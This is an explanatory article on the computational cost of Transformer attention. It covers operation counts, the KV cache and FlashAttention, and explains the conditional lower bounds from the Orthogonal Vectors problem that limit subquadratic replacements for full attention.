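# Whether subquadratic attention can match full attention, and what the lower bounds prove

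## What attention computes, what it costs, and what it would mean to match it

A Transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models, uses attention to combine information from different places in a text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each token's vector by comparing the token with the others and mixing in information from those that match it best. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation model built on attention instead of the recurrent networks used in earlier systems.

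Full attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Researchers have proposed many replacements that need less computation, but complexity theorists have proved, under certain hypotheses, that some of what people want from a replacement is impossible. Whether such a replacement can match full attention depends a good deal on what counts as matching it.

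### One attention head

An attention layer runs several copies of the attention operation, called heads, in parallel. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight. Each head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query is like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. Queries and keys each have d coordinates, where d is the head dimension, typically 64 or 128. The sequence length n is the number of tokens.

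The score of token i's query against token j's key is their inner product (multiply the coordinates in pairs and add up) divided by the square root of d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The head then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

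Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the coordinates of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d is large, unscaled scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

A model that writes text from left to right also needs a causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their exponentials are zero. Below, "full attention" means softmax attention that computes a score for every permitted pair of tokens.

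This example uses three tokens, a causal mask and a head with d = 4, so √d = 2. The values have only two coordinates, to save space.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (10, 10) |

Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and its output is its own value, (10, 0). Token 2's query has inner product 2 with both permitted keys, so both scores are 1, the weights are one half each, and the output is (5, 5). For token 3, the inner products are 4, 0 and 2, which gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the output is (9.10, 3.35). Softmax gives every permitted token a nonzero weight because exponentials are always positive, so token 2 receives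 9 percent of the weight here even though its score is 0.

### Where the square comes from

The example took six scores, one for the first token, two for the second and three for the third. For n tokens, a causal mask leaves n(n+1)/2 pairs, compared with n² without the mask. Each score takes about 2d operations (d multiplications and about as many additions), and adding the weighted value to the output takes another 2d if values also have d coordinates. That makes 4n²d operations per head without the mask. *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating attention on graphics processors, reaches the same count by treating the work as two matrix products.

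A text of one million tokens has 10¹² token pairs, and with a head dimension of 128, attention takes 5.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per head. *FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, reports a top measured rate of 1,613 trillion operations per second for attention on Nvidia's B200 processor. At that rate, one head takes about a third of a second. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads would need about 22 minutes on one such processor for attention alone, or 11 with the causal mask.

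The remaining work in a layer grows only linearly. It consists of the matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and final output, together with a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the two parts under typical proportions and finds that the ratio of attention to everything else is n/8D, where D is the width of the model (the number of heads times the head dimension). For D = 8,192, one layer's forward pass comes to roughly the following numbers of operations, without a mask:

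| Sequence length | Attention over pairs | Rest of the layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1 to 8 |
| 65,536 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 15 to 1 |

A causal mask halves the attention column, which doubles the length at which attention accounts for most of the compute. Either way, the quadratic term is a small share of a large model's compute at a few thousand tokens and most of it at a million. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues compared attention, which takes on the order of n²d operations, with a recurrent layer, which takes on the order of nd². Attention took fewer operations whenever the number of tokens in the sentence (n) was smaller than the dimension of the vectors (d), as it usually was in translation.

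The input and output of attention are small enough that they don't by themselves require quadratic time. Alman and Song point out in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the input is three matrices of nd numbers each, and the output also has nd numbers. Only the intermediate table of scores has n² entries. Any method that writes out this table must take quadratic time, but a method that uses the table without writing it out might run in time nearly proportional to n.

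### Prefill and decoding

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the attention work is quadratic in the prompt's length. In decoding, it produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on the one before.

The naive way to decode is to run the whole text through the model again for every new token. Generating n tokens this way takes on the order of n³ operations in attention, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. Most of that work is unnecessary because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from depending on later ones. Their keys and values never change, so the system can store them in what is called the KV cache. For each new token, the model then computes only that token's query, key and value, and one score against each stored key. With a million tokens in the cache and d = 128,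 that is about 5 × 10⁸ operations per head, a millionth of the unmasked count for prefill.

The attention computation in each decoding step therefore grows linearly with the length of the text so far, so the total grows quadratically with the length of the output. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the total for generating g tokens after a prompt of p tokens as proportional to pg + g(g+1)/2. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on models that edit text, counts the same amount of attention arithmetic for a causal pass over n tokens as for cached decoding up to token n.

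The cache also takes up a lot of memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, How To Scale Your Model calculates a cache of 6.7 gigabytes for a single text of 8,192 tokens. The same formula gives about 820 gigabytes at a million tokens, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model's weights. Newer models let several heads share keys and values, which divides the cache's size by a constant, but the cache still grows with the text.

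Decoding must also read the whole cache for every new token, and it performs only about one operation per byte read. The processor in the textbook's example can do 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. So arithmetic usually limits the speed of attention in prefill, while memory reads usually limit it in decoding. A method that saves arithmetic but still reads the entire cache does little to speed up decoding.

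### FlashAttention

Memory traffic can slow down prefill and training too, if the software moves data unnecessarily. A graphics processor has a large, slow main memory and a small, fast memory on the chip. The standard implementation of attention writes the full table of scores to the slow memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, then writes the weights and reads those back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids these transfers. It loads the queries, keys and values in blocks that fit on the chip, finishes the work on each block there, and never writes the full table to the slow memory.

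The softmax denominator depends on all the scores in a row, so to work in blocks the algorithm keeps a running maximum, a running sum of exponentials and a running output. Suppose it processes token 3 of the example in two blocks. After keys 1 and 2, with scores 2 and 0, the maximum is 2. Measured relative to that maximum, the exponentials are 1 and 0.135, their sum is 1.135, and the undivided output is (10, 1.35). Key 3, with score 1, adds 0.368 to the sum and (3.68, 3.68) to the output. Dividing the new output, (13.68, 5.03), by the new sum, 1.503, gives (9.10, 3.35), the same answer as before. If key 3 had scored above 2, the algorithm would have rescaled the earlier totals to the new maximum.

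The method is exact, apart from ordinary rounding, and the extra memory it needs grows only linearly with n. The number of operations remains on the order of n²d, and it rises in training because the algorithm recomputes scores that the standard method stores. In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for the standard method. Traffic to slow memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The traffic is still quadratic in n, but with a far smaller constant, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes.

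Later versions of FlashAttention were written for newer processors. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reached 740 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's H100, and Zadouri and colleagues later got more than twice that from the B200. When attention takes up most of the computing time, doubling its speed lets the same processor handle a text about 1.4 times as long in the same time.

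### What "truly subquadratic" means

In big-O notation, an algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for all large enough n, it takes at most c·n² steps for some constant c. The notation omits c, so a method that does one eighth of the work of full attention at every length is still quadratic. An algorithm is truly subquadratic if it runs in O(n^(2−ε)) time for some fixed ε greater than zero. Its advantage over a quadratic method grows without limit as the text gets longer. The strongest results about attention concern almost linear time, written n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

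Theorists added the word "truly" because of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. They had long based other results on the assumption that no subquadratic algorithm for it exists. In 2014, according to a footnote in *Conditional Lower Bounds for Dynamic Geometric Measure Problems* (2021), Grønlund and Pettie found one that was very slightly subquadratic, so theorists had to make the assumption more precise.

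Whether an algorithm is truly subquadratic is a poor guide to how much time it saves at any particular length. *Shaving Two Logs for Discrete and Continuous Fréchet Distance* (2026) computes a measure of how far apart two curves are, and improves on n² by about the square of log n. At n = one million that is a factor of roughly 400, ignoring constants and smaller terms, but the algorithm is not truly subquadratic. A truly subquadratic algorithm, such as the one for 3SUM in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), need not save much at practical sizes. An exponent of 1.999 would qualify, and at n = one million it would save only about 1.4 percent. A proof that rules out truly subquadratic attention would therefore still allow very large practical speed-ups, as long as they do not keep growing like a power of n.

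### Three meanings of "match"

One way for a faster method to match full attention is to produce the same output on every input, up to a stated error. Alman and Song define the problem this way: given queries, keys and values whose entries are at most B in absolute value, an algorithm must return a matrix in which every entry is within ε of the true one. Suppose a method saved work in the three-token example by ignoring token 2, which had the smallest weight. Token 3's output would become (10, 2.69) instead of (9.10, 3.35). The larger error is 0.90, so the method passes on this input if ε is 1 and fails if ε is 0.1. It has to pass on every permitted input, including ones that no real text would produce.

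Another standard requires only that the subquadratic model be able to solve the same tasks. Alman and Yu (2024) use this standard in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, where their main example is finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. They show that a single attention head, with small networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold, and then ask whether any truly subquadratic algorithm could do the same. The model's internal values don't matter under this standard, so even a replacement with no queries or keys would count as a match if its answers were right.

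In practice, most people who build models use "match" more loosely, to mean that the subquadratic model scores as well as the full-attention model after training. The original case for the Transformer rested on the same kind of evidence. "Attention Is All You Need" reported a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier systems, but did not prove that attention could do everything a recurrent network can.

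A proof about one of these does not settle the others. Even if no fast algorithm can reproduce attention's output on every input, a different design may solve the same tasks, and a crude approximation may do well on the inputs that trained models produce. Even if no fast model can find the most similar pair among n documents for large n, a fast model and a full-attention model may get equal scores on a benchmark that doesn't test this. And a proof that suitable weights exist for a Transformer does not guarantee that training will find them.

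If a fast method reproduced every output of full attention to within a small enough error, it could replace full attention inside an existing model, and the model should keep its abilities and scores. Alman and Song chose a permitted error that shrinks as a power of n so that errors would stay small across many successive attention operations. But their fast algorithm works only when the entries of the queries and keys are small, and whether a trained model meets that condition has to be measured. Equal test scores are evidence only about the tests and text lengths tried, and a model that matches full attention at 8,000 tokens may fall behind at a million.

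## Does recall over all pairs of tokens require quadratic work?

A common argument holds that no method can match full attention with less computation, because processing a token may require information from any earlier token. Which one depends on the text, so the model can't select it in advance. The model therefore has to check every earlier token for each new one, which takes quadratic work over the whole text.

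On the discussion site Hacker News, refulgentis wrote that n² is "a mathematical consequence of what attention is," not a setting someone chose. In another thread there, thomasahle wrote that quadratic time "seems inherent to the problem." That thread discussed *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, in which Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026) claim that a computer can evaluate attention to any precision without the work per token growing as the text gets longer.

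The explainer *Why is attention quadratic?* traces the quadratic cost to the assumption that any pair of tokens might matter. Letting each token attend only to its recent neighbours doesn't answer this argument, because information from a distant token must then pass from layer to layer, which the explainer compares to a bucket brigade.

The argument is correct for a single query. If the keys are unordered, an algorithm that skips one can't rule out that it was the match, so in the worst case it must read all n. But n queries don't necessarily need n separate searches, because they all search the same keys. An algorithm can organise the keys once and reuse the result for every query.

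### Many dependencies, few steps

The number of pairs that affect a result does not determine how much work it takes to compute. For example, multiplying every number in (1, 2, 3) by every number in (4, 5, 6) and adding the nine products gives 90. Adding up each list first and multiplying the totals, 6 × 15, gives the same answer with one multiplication. For two lists of n numbers, the second method takes about 2n steps and accounts for all n² products exactly.

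The same trick doesn't work for attention because of the exponential in the softmax. If the weights were plain inner products, an algorithm could combine the keys and values into one total and then apply each query to it.

The discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of n samples into n frequencies, is a less obvious case. Each output is a weighted sum of all n inputs, so the direct method takes about n² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform splits the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones and transforms each half. It then takes one number from each half's transform, multiplies one of them by a constant, and produces two outputs by adding and subtracting the pair. Splitting repeatedly gives about log₂ n rounds of roughly n operations each. For a million samples, that is about 20 rounds and 2 × 10⁷ operations, compared with 10¹² for the direct method.

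However, the weights in a Fourier transform are the same for every signal, and the fast algorithm relies on their regular pattern. Attention computes its weights from the text, and they may not have such a pattern. The algorithm therefore shows that n² dependencies don't imply n² steps, but it doesn't provide a fast way to compute attention.

### Exact recall with a table

Recall is a closer test because the positions that have to interact depend on the text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) studied associative recall, which means returning the value that followed a given key earlier in the text. For example, a reader who has seen "Hakuna Matata means no worries" can complete a later "Hakuna Matata means" with "no worries".

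The task matters for ordinary text too. Arora and colleagues found that attention models predicted text better than models built from gated convolutions, which are layers that mix tokens with learned filters and require less computation. On average, 82 percent of the difference came from tokens that completed a pair that had already appeared in the same text and was not very common in the training data, although these made up only 6.4 percent of all tokens.

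In the formal version of the task, the model must find, for each token, an identical earlier token and return the token that came right after it. After the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, for example, the queries A, C, F, E and B should return 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang explain in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that attention can do this in two layers. The first layer shifts each key forward by one position so that it sits with its value. The second compares every query with every key and copies the value that sits with the matching key.

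Arora and colleagues then showed that not all those comparisons are necessary. An ordinary program can read the text once, keeping a table of the keys it has seen. In the example below, a question mark stands for a value the program has to recall, and the value of B changes partway through.

| Step | Next in the text | What the program does | Table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 4 | Stores 4 under A | A: 4 |
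| 2 | B 3 | Stores 3 under B | A: 4, B: 3 |
| 3 | A ? | Looks up A, returns 4 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| 4 | C 6 | Stores 6 under C | A: 4, B: 3, C: 6 |
| 5 | B 9 | Replaces 3 with 9 | A: 4, B: 9, C: 6 |
| 6 | B ? | Looks up B, returns 9 | A: 4, B: 9, C: 6 |
| 7 | A ? | Looks up A, returns 4 | A: 4, B: 9, C: 6 |
| 8 | C ? | Looks up C, returns 6 | A: 4, B: 9, C: 6 |

The program uses the table eight times, whereas checking each query against every earlier pair would take 14 comparisons, two at step 3 and four at each of steps 6, 7 and 8. The program satisfies the causal mask because the table never contains anything from later in the text. It returns the latest value for a repeated key, but it could just as easily store a running sum and a count, and return the average. An attention head also averages the values when two matching keys have equal scores that far exceed the rest.

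The program still needs a quick way to find a key in the table. One way is hashing, which computes an address from the key and stores the value there. To look up a key, the program repeats the calculation and goes to that address. Two keys sometimes get the same address, but this is rare if the calculation is chosen at random and the table has enough space. The expected number of steps per lookup then stays constant however many keys the table holds, so the total time is about linear in n.

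Arora and colleagues used a deterministic method that keeps the keys in sorted order in a search tree, where each comparison rules out about half of the remaining keys. With a million keys, each lookup takes about 20 comparisons, so a million lookups take about 2 × 10⁷, and building the tree takes about as many again. Comparing every query with every key would take 10¹². For n keys of d bits each and n lookups, the search tree takes on the order of dn log n steps in total.

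### Doing it in parallel

A program that handles tokens one after another is poorly suited to a neural network that processes all positions at once. Arora and colleagues say a network that imitated the program step by step would need on the order of n layers, so they designed a parallel version.

The parallel algorithm cuts the sequence in half, sorts the keys in the first half, and searches them for the queries in the second half. It does the same within each half, then within each quarter, and so on. With eight records, the algorithm looks up the query at position 7 among the keys at positions 1 to 4 when it splits the whole sequence, and among those at 5 and 6 when it splits the second half. These two searches cover each earlier record exactly once. All the searches can run at the same time. The total work is on the order of dn(log n)², which for a million tokens is about 2,500 times less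 than dn², ignoring constants.

Arora and colleagues also proved that a gated-convolution model can carry out this algorithm with a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n. The models they trained did not learn such an efficient solution. On texts of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task with vectors of 64 coordinates at every length. Two-layer gated convolutions exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many coordinates as the text had tokens. The failure of these layers is therefore weak evidence about whether recall itself requires quadratic work.

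### Memory still has to grow

The table saves time, but it grows with every new key. In the Hacker News thread, the user amluto described a prompt that lists n numbered strings and ends with a request for string number k. Because the request comes after the list and could be for any string, the model has to store them all, which a fixed-size memory can't do once the list is long enough.

Exact recall needs memory proportional to what the model may have to return, but it does not need time proportional to n². The same commenter called sharply focused attention "a plain linear search" and argued that anyone claiming to do it in less than linear time should explain where the loss is. For exact matches, a hash table does each lookup in constant expected time without loss, provided its memory can grow. A KV cache already grows linearly with the text, so adding a table of similar size would keep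 memory growth linear.

### Near matches

Hashing and sorting both work because the query is identical to the key, which attention does not require. In the three-token example of the previous section, token 3's query was (2, 0, 1, 0), and its best match was the key (2, 0, 0, 1), with an inner product of 4. No key equalled the query, so a hash table would have returned nothing. Changing even one coordinate of a key generally changes its address to an unrelated one.

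Recall in language often depends on near matches. For example, a model may read a physician's fee and later be asked what the doctor charged. Arora and colleagues note that models often have to recall between synonymous phrases or more abstract concepts.

One of their experiments shows that a simple test for exact repetition can identify many of the tokens that need attention. They added attention to three layers of a gated-convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but applied it only to tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full-attention model of similar size. Applying attention to random tokens instead raised perplexity to 12.94. Applying it to every token in those three layers lowered perplexity to 8.59, so tokens that weren't repeats also benefited. The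 model still compared each selected token with all the keys, so the experiment doesn't show that a hash table can replace that search.

Finding the nearest match quickly is easy in one dimension. If the keys are 3, 8, 15 and 22 and the query is 14, the algorithm can search the sorted list to find that 14 falls between 8 and 15, then compare only those two. In two or three dimensions, it can divide space into cells and look in the cells around the query. In 64 dimensions, cutting each coordinate's range in half already makes 2⁶⁴ cells, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With a million keys, almost all of the cells would be empty, and the nearest match might lie across any of the boundaries.

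Search engines nevertheless routinely look up vectors with hundreds of coordinates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* asks why nobody has built subquadratic attention this way, since most tokens receive negligible weight and vector search handles similar problems efficiently. Vector search methods may work well on the vectors a trained model produces, but their guarantees are weaker than those for exact lookup.

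Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy for algorithms that may return a key up to 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one. Every algorithm they knew of took at least n^(1−O(ε)) time per query, which approaches the time needed to check all n keys as ε shrinks. If the exponent were exactly 1 − ε, a search through a million keys would take about 1,000 steps at ε = 0.5 but about 250,000 at ε = 0.1. A loose tolerance may be fine for finding similar web pages, but not for looking up an entry in a list of numbered strings, where the second-best key belongs to the wrong string.

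Chen and Williams also studied the problem of finding the pair of vectors, one from each of two lists, with the largest inner product. Attention with large enough scores puts nearly all of each query's weight on its best key, and the best pair is the best of these n matches. For vectors of zeros and ones with c log n coordinates, where c is any constant, the fastest algorithm they cite takes n^(2−Õ(1/√c)) time. (The tilde hides logarithmic factors.) Making the vectors four times as long roughly halves the reduction in the exponent below 2, so the bound gives no fixed reduction that holds for every c.

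They then proved that a truly subquadratic algorithm for this problem exists if and only if one exists for the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which asks whether any pair of vectors has an inner product of zero. The equivalence also holds for finding a pair whose inner product is within a factor of 100 of the largest. As of November 2026, theorists knew of no truly subquadratic algorithm for any of these problems.

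### No known shortcut is not a proof

Nobody has proved, without assuming an unproved hypothesis, that attention on a general-purpose computer needs near-quadratic time. The need to read the input and write the output gives only a linear lower bound. Theorists have proved unconditional lower bounds for a related problem, searching a stored collection for a string that matches a partly specified pattern, but Chen and Williams describe the gap between those bounds and the best known methods as very large.

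Failed attempts to find a faster algorithm are, by themselves, weak evidence that none exists, as the history of 3SUM shows. Computational Complexity's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note its author wrote about two years earlier on why people thought 3SUM had no truly subquadratic algorithm. The reasons were the many failed attempts to find one, which the note says are "not mathematical evidence," and the author's own opinion. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* gave an O(n^1.9992)-time algorithm for 3SUM.

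The new algorithm relies on a result about tables much like attention's table of scores. If one matrix holds n vectors with d integer coordinates and another holds n more, their product contains all n² inner products. The paper shows how to compute a chosen set of these together in fewer operations than computing them one by one, so even an algorithm that needs particular scores doesn't have to compute each separately. This is no use for attention in practice, because the set can include at most 1/√d of the table and n must be at least d¹⁸, which is about 10³⁸ for d = 128.

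The case that attention needs nearly quadratic time therefore depends on conditional lower bounds, which are proofs that a fast algorithm for attention would also solve some other problem faster than a stated hypothesis allows. Theorists derived most of these bounds from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The bounds now rest on the conjecture that the Orthogonal Vectors problem has no truly subquadratic algorithm.

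## How a fast attention algorithm would solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem

The Orthogonal Vectors problem (OV) is to decide, given two lists of n vectors whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, whether some vector a in the first list and some vector b in the second have an inner product of zero. The inner product counts the positions where both vectors have a 1, so it is zero exactly when they have no 1 in common.

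For example, suppose each vector marks which of four days a person needs a desk, and a manager wants to know whether anyone on one team can share a desk with anyone on another. The first team has a₁ = (1, 1, 0, 1) and a₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0), and the second has b₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1). The inner products are a₁·b₁ = 1, a₁·b₂ = 2, a₂·b₁ = 1 and a₂·b₂ = 0. Because the last product is 0, the people represented by a₂ and b₂ never need a desk on the same day, so they can share one.

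Checking every pair takes about n²d steps for vectors with d coordinates. When d is small, removing duplicates first saves most of that work. Only 1,024 different 0/1 vectors have 10 coordinates, so two lists of a million such vectors leave about a million pairs to check instead of 10¹². Removing duplicates stops helping as d grows. The best known algorithms for OV are truly subquadratic only when d is at most proportional to log n, according to Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*.

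*Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Rubinstein, 2018) states the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis in this form: for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves OV with d = c log n in O(n^(2−δ)) time. An O(n^1.99) algorithm may exist for d = 5 log n, but if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm runs that fast when d is some larger multiple of log n.

### Turning vectors into queries and keys

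A reduction from OV to attention quickly converts the two lists into queries, keys and values, chosen so that the answer to OV can be read from attention's outputs. The version below is a simple illustration. The published proofs are more elaborate because they must use smaller numbers.

1. For each vector a in the first list, make a query equal to −β times a, where β is a positive number.
2. For each vector b in the second list, make a key equal to b, with value 1.
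3. Add one extra key whose coordinates are all zero, with value 0.
4. Run attention without a causal mask and look at the n outputs.

If the head divides its scores by √d, multiplying every query by √d cancels the division. The score of a against b is then −β(a · b), and its exponential is the weight before normalisation. An orthogonal b gets a weight of e⁰ = 1, and any other b gets at most e^(−β). The extra key always gets a weight of 1. If S is the total weight of the n keys made from the second list, the output for a is

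output = (S × 1 + 1 × 0) / (S + 1) = S / (S + 1)

The extra key is necessary because without it every value would be 1, and so would every weighted average of them.

Let β = ln(2n), so that e^(−β) = 1/(2n). If a is orthogonal to some b, that key contributes 1 to S, so S is at least 1. The output S/(S + 1) increases with S, so it is at least 1/2. If a is not orthogonal to any b, each of the n keys contributes at most 1/(2n), so S is at most 1/2 and the output is at most (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

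In the desk example n = 2, so β = ln 4, about 1.39, and each shared day divides the weight by 4:

| Query made from | Weight of b₁ | Weight of b₂ | Weight of extra key | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.238 |
| a₂ | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.556 |

The output for a₂ is above 1/2, so a₂ has an orthogonal partner, and the output for a₁ is below 1/3, so a₁ has none.

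With a million vectors in each list, β is ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5. A key that overlaps with the query in one coordinate gets a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A million such keys together weigh 0.5, half as much as one orthogonal key. The attention algorithm doesn't have to be very accurate. A program that compares each output with 5/12, the midpoint between 1/3 and 1/2, gets the right answer as long as every output is off by less than 1/12.

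Writing down the queries and keys takes about nd steps, and checking the outputs takes n. When d is proportional to log n, both are close to linear in n. An algorithm that computed attention to this accuracy in O(n^1.9) time for every such d would therefore let us solve OV in O(n^1.9) time, which the hypothesis rules out.

The reduction works in only one direction. A fast algorithm for OV would invalidate this argument against fast attention, but would not necessarily provide a fast way to compute attention.

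A causal mask makes little difference. The tokens that carry the keys can come first, followed by those that carry the queries, for a total of 2n + 1 tokens. The later tokens also have keys, so we add a coordinate to keep these from interfering. It is −β in every query, 1 in the keys of the later tokens, and 0 in all other keys. Each unwanted key then has a weight of 1/(2n), and its value can be 0. Up to n of them add at most 1/2 to the denominator, so the output is at least 1/2.5 = 0.4 when a has an orthogonal partner, and still at most 1/3 when it has none.

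Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give a reduction that needs no extra key and recovers more information. They start from the problem of finding each query's largest inner product with any key, and use each key as its own value. For OV, the query is again a negative multiple of a, so the output is an average of the vectors b, weighted towards those that overlap least with a. The inner product of a with that output is the average overlap under the same weights. This average exceeds the smallest overlap by at most (ln n)/β. For a million vectors and their choice of β = 160, that bound is about 0.09. Overlaps are whole numbers, so rounding the average gives the smallest overlap exactly.

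### Why this version needs large entries

In the elementary reduction, the score has to fall by ln(2n) when the overlap goes from 0 to 1. A single coordinate must cause the entire drop, so the query and key entries have to be large. Alman and Song divide inner products by d instead of √d, so the query entry times the key entry must equal d ln(2n). For a million vectors with d = 128, that product is about 1,857, which makes each entry about 43 if the two are the same size.

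When d grows in proportion to log n, so do these entries. Alman and Song's fast algorithm covers only entries that grow more slowly than the square root of log n, so neither it nor the elementary reduction applies to entry sizes between these two rates.

Smaller entries would be enough if non-orthogonal pairs overlapped more. If every such pair shared a 1 in at least a tenth of the coordinates, the drop in score would be spread over d/10 coordinates, and entries of √(10 ln(2n)), about 12 for a million vectors, would be enough for any d. OV instances don't guarantee this much overlap, because two vectors may share a 1 in only one coordinate out of hundreds. Repeating every coordinate ten times doesn't help, because it multiplies both the overlap and the number of coordinates by ten.

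### Gap amplification

Gap amplification turns a difference of one coordinate into a difference of a constant fraction of all coordinates. Rubinstein did this for the approximate closest pair problem. The input is again two lists of vectors of zeros and ones, and the distance between two vectors is the number of coordinates in which they differ. An algorithm must find a pair, one vector from each list, whose distance is at most 1 + ε times the smallest. Rubinstein proved that if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is true, then for every exponent below 2 there is some ε > 0 for which no algorithm with that exponent solves the problem, even when the dimension is only proportional to log n.

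The proof starts from a game with three players. Alice has the vector a, Bob has the vector b, and Merlin knows both but may lie. Merlin wants to convince Alice that a and b are never both 1 in the same position, and Alice wants to check this while receiving only a short message from Bob.

The players divide the d coordinates into T blocks of d/T coordinates each. For each position within a block, they can then count how many of the T coordinates at that position, one from each block, are 1 in both vectors. The vectors are orthogonal exactly when every count is zero.

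An error-correcting code extends this list of counts into a longer list. Any two different valid extended lists differ in at least a tenth of their entries. The code also lets Alice calculate any single entry of the true list from her own vector and T symbols sent by Bob.

Merlin sends Alice a list he claims is the extended list. She confirms that the list is valid and all its counts are zero, then picks an entry at random and checks it with Bob's help. If the vectors overlap, Merlin's list differs from the true one in at least a tenth of its entries, so Alice catches the lie with probability at least 10 percent. After seven independent checks, the chance that she still accepts is below one half.

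Rubinstein then turns the game into vectors. Let R be the number of random choices that Alice and Bob might make, and M the number of different messages that Bob might send. The new vector for b has RM coordinates, one for each combination of a random choice and a message, with a 1 where Bob would send that message after that choice. There is a new vector for a for each message that Merlin might send, with a 1 where Alice would accept given Merlin's message. The inner product of a new vector for a and the new vector for b is the number of random choices on which Alice accepts. If a and b are orthogonal, this is R when Merlin sends the true message. Otherwise it is at most R/2, whatever Merlin sends.

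After padding to make the number of ones equal, the distance is R(M − 1) when a and b are orthogonal and at least RM when they are not. The vectors have 2RM coordinates. If M were 16, the distance would be 15R or at least 16R out of 32R coordinates, a difference of at least one coordinate in 32, however long the original vectors were.

The drawback is that the first list gets longer, because each a now has a copy for every possible message from Merlin. Cutting the vectors into more blocks shortens Merlin's message and reduces the number of copies, but it also lengthens Bob's message, which increases M and narrows the gap. With T fixed at a large constant, the number of copies is only a small power of n, and the gap is still a constant. Earlier constructions of this kind used a less efficient code that forced T to grow with log n, which made the gap vanish. Rubinstein replaced that code with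 algebraic geometry codes.

### From closest pairs to attention

Alman and Song prove their lower bound by using attention to solve approximate closest pair. They first append to each vector its complement, which swaps the zeros and ones. Every vector then has ones in exactly half of its coordinates, so a smaller distance always means a larger inner product. They also replace the search for the closest pair with a series of tests for whether some pair is within distance t or all pairs are farther apart than (1 + ε)t. A binary search over t needs only about log n such tests.

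When t is very small compared with the dimension, attention isn't necessary, because a program can list every vector within distance t of each vector a in the first list and look each one up in a table of the second list. For larger t, Alman and Song build queries from the first list and keys from the second, and give each key the value 1. They then add n padding keys with value 0 and use extra coordinates to give all the padding keys the same score, at least as high as any real key can reach.

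The padding is needed because softmax divides each row by its total weight, so a large weight could disappear if the rest of the row were large too. With the padding, every row's total weight lies between n and 2n times the weight of one padding key. The denominator therefore varies by at most a factor of two between queries, and the output shows how much weight the real keys received. Alman and Song scale the entries so that one close key outweighs each far key by a factor of at least n¹⁰, which means even n far keys together weigh much less than one close key.

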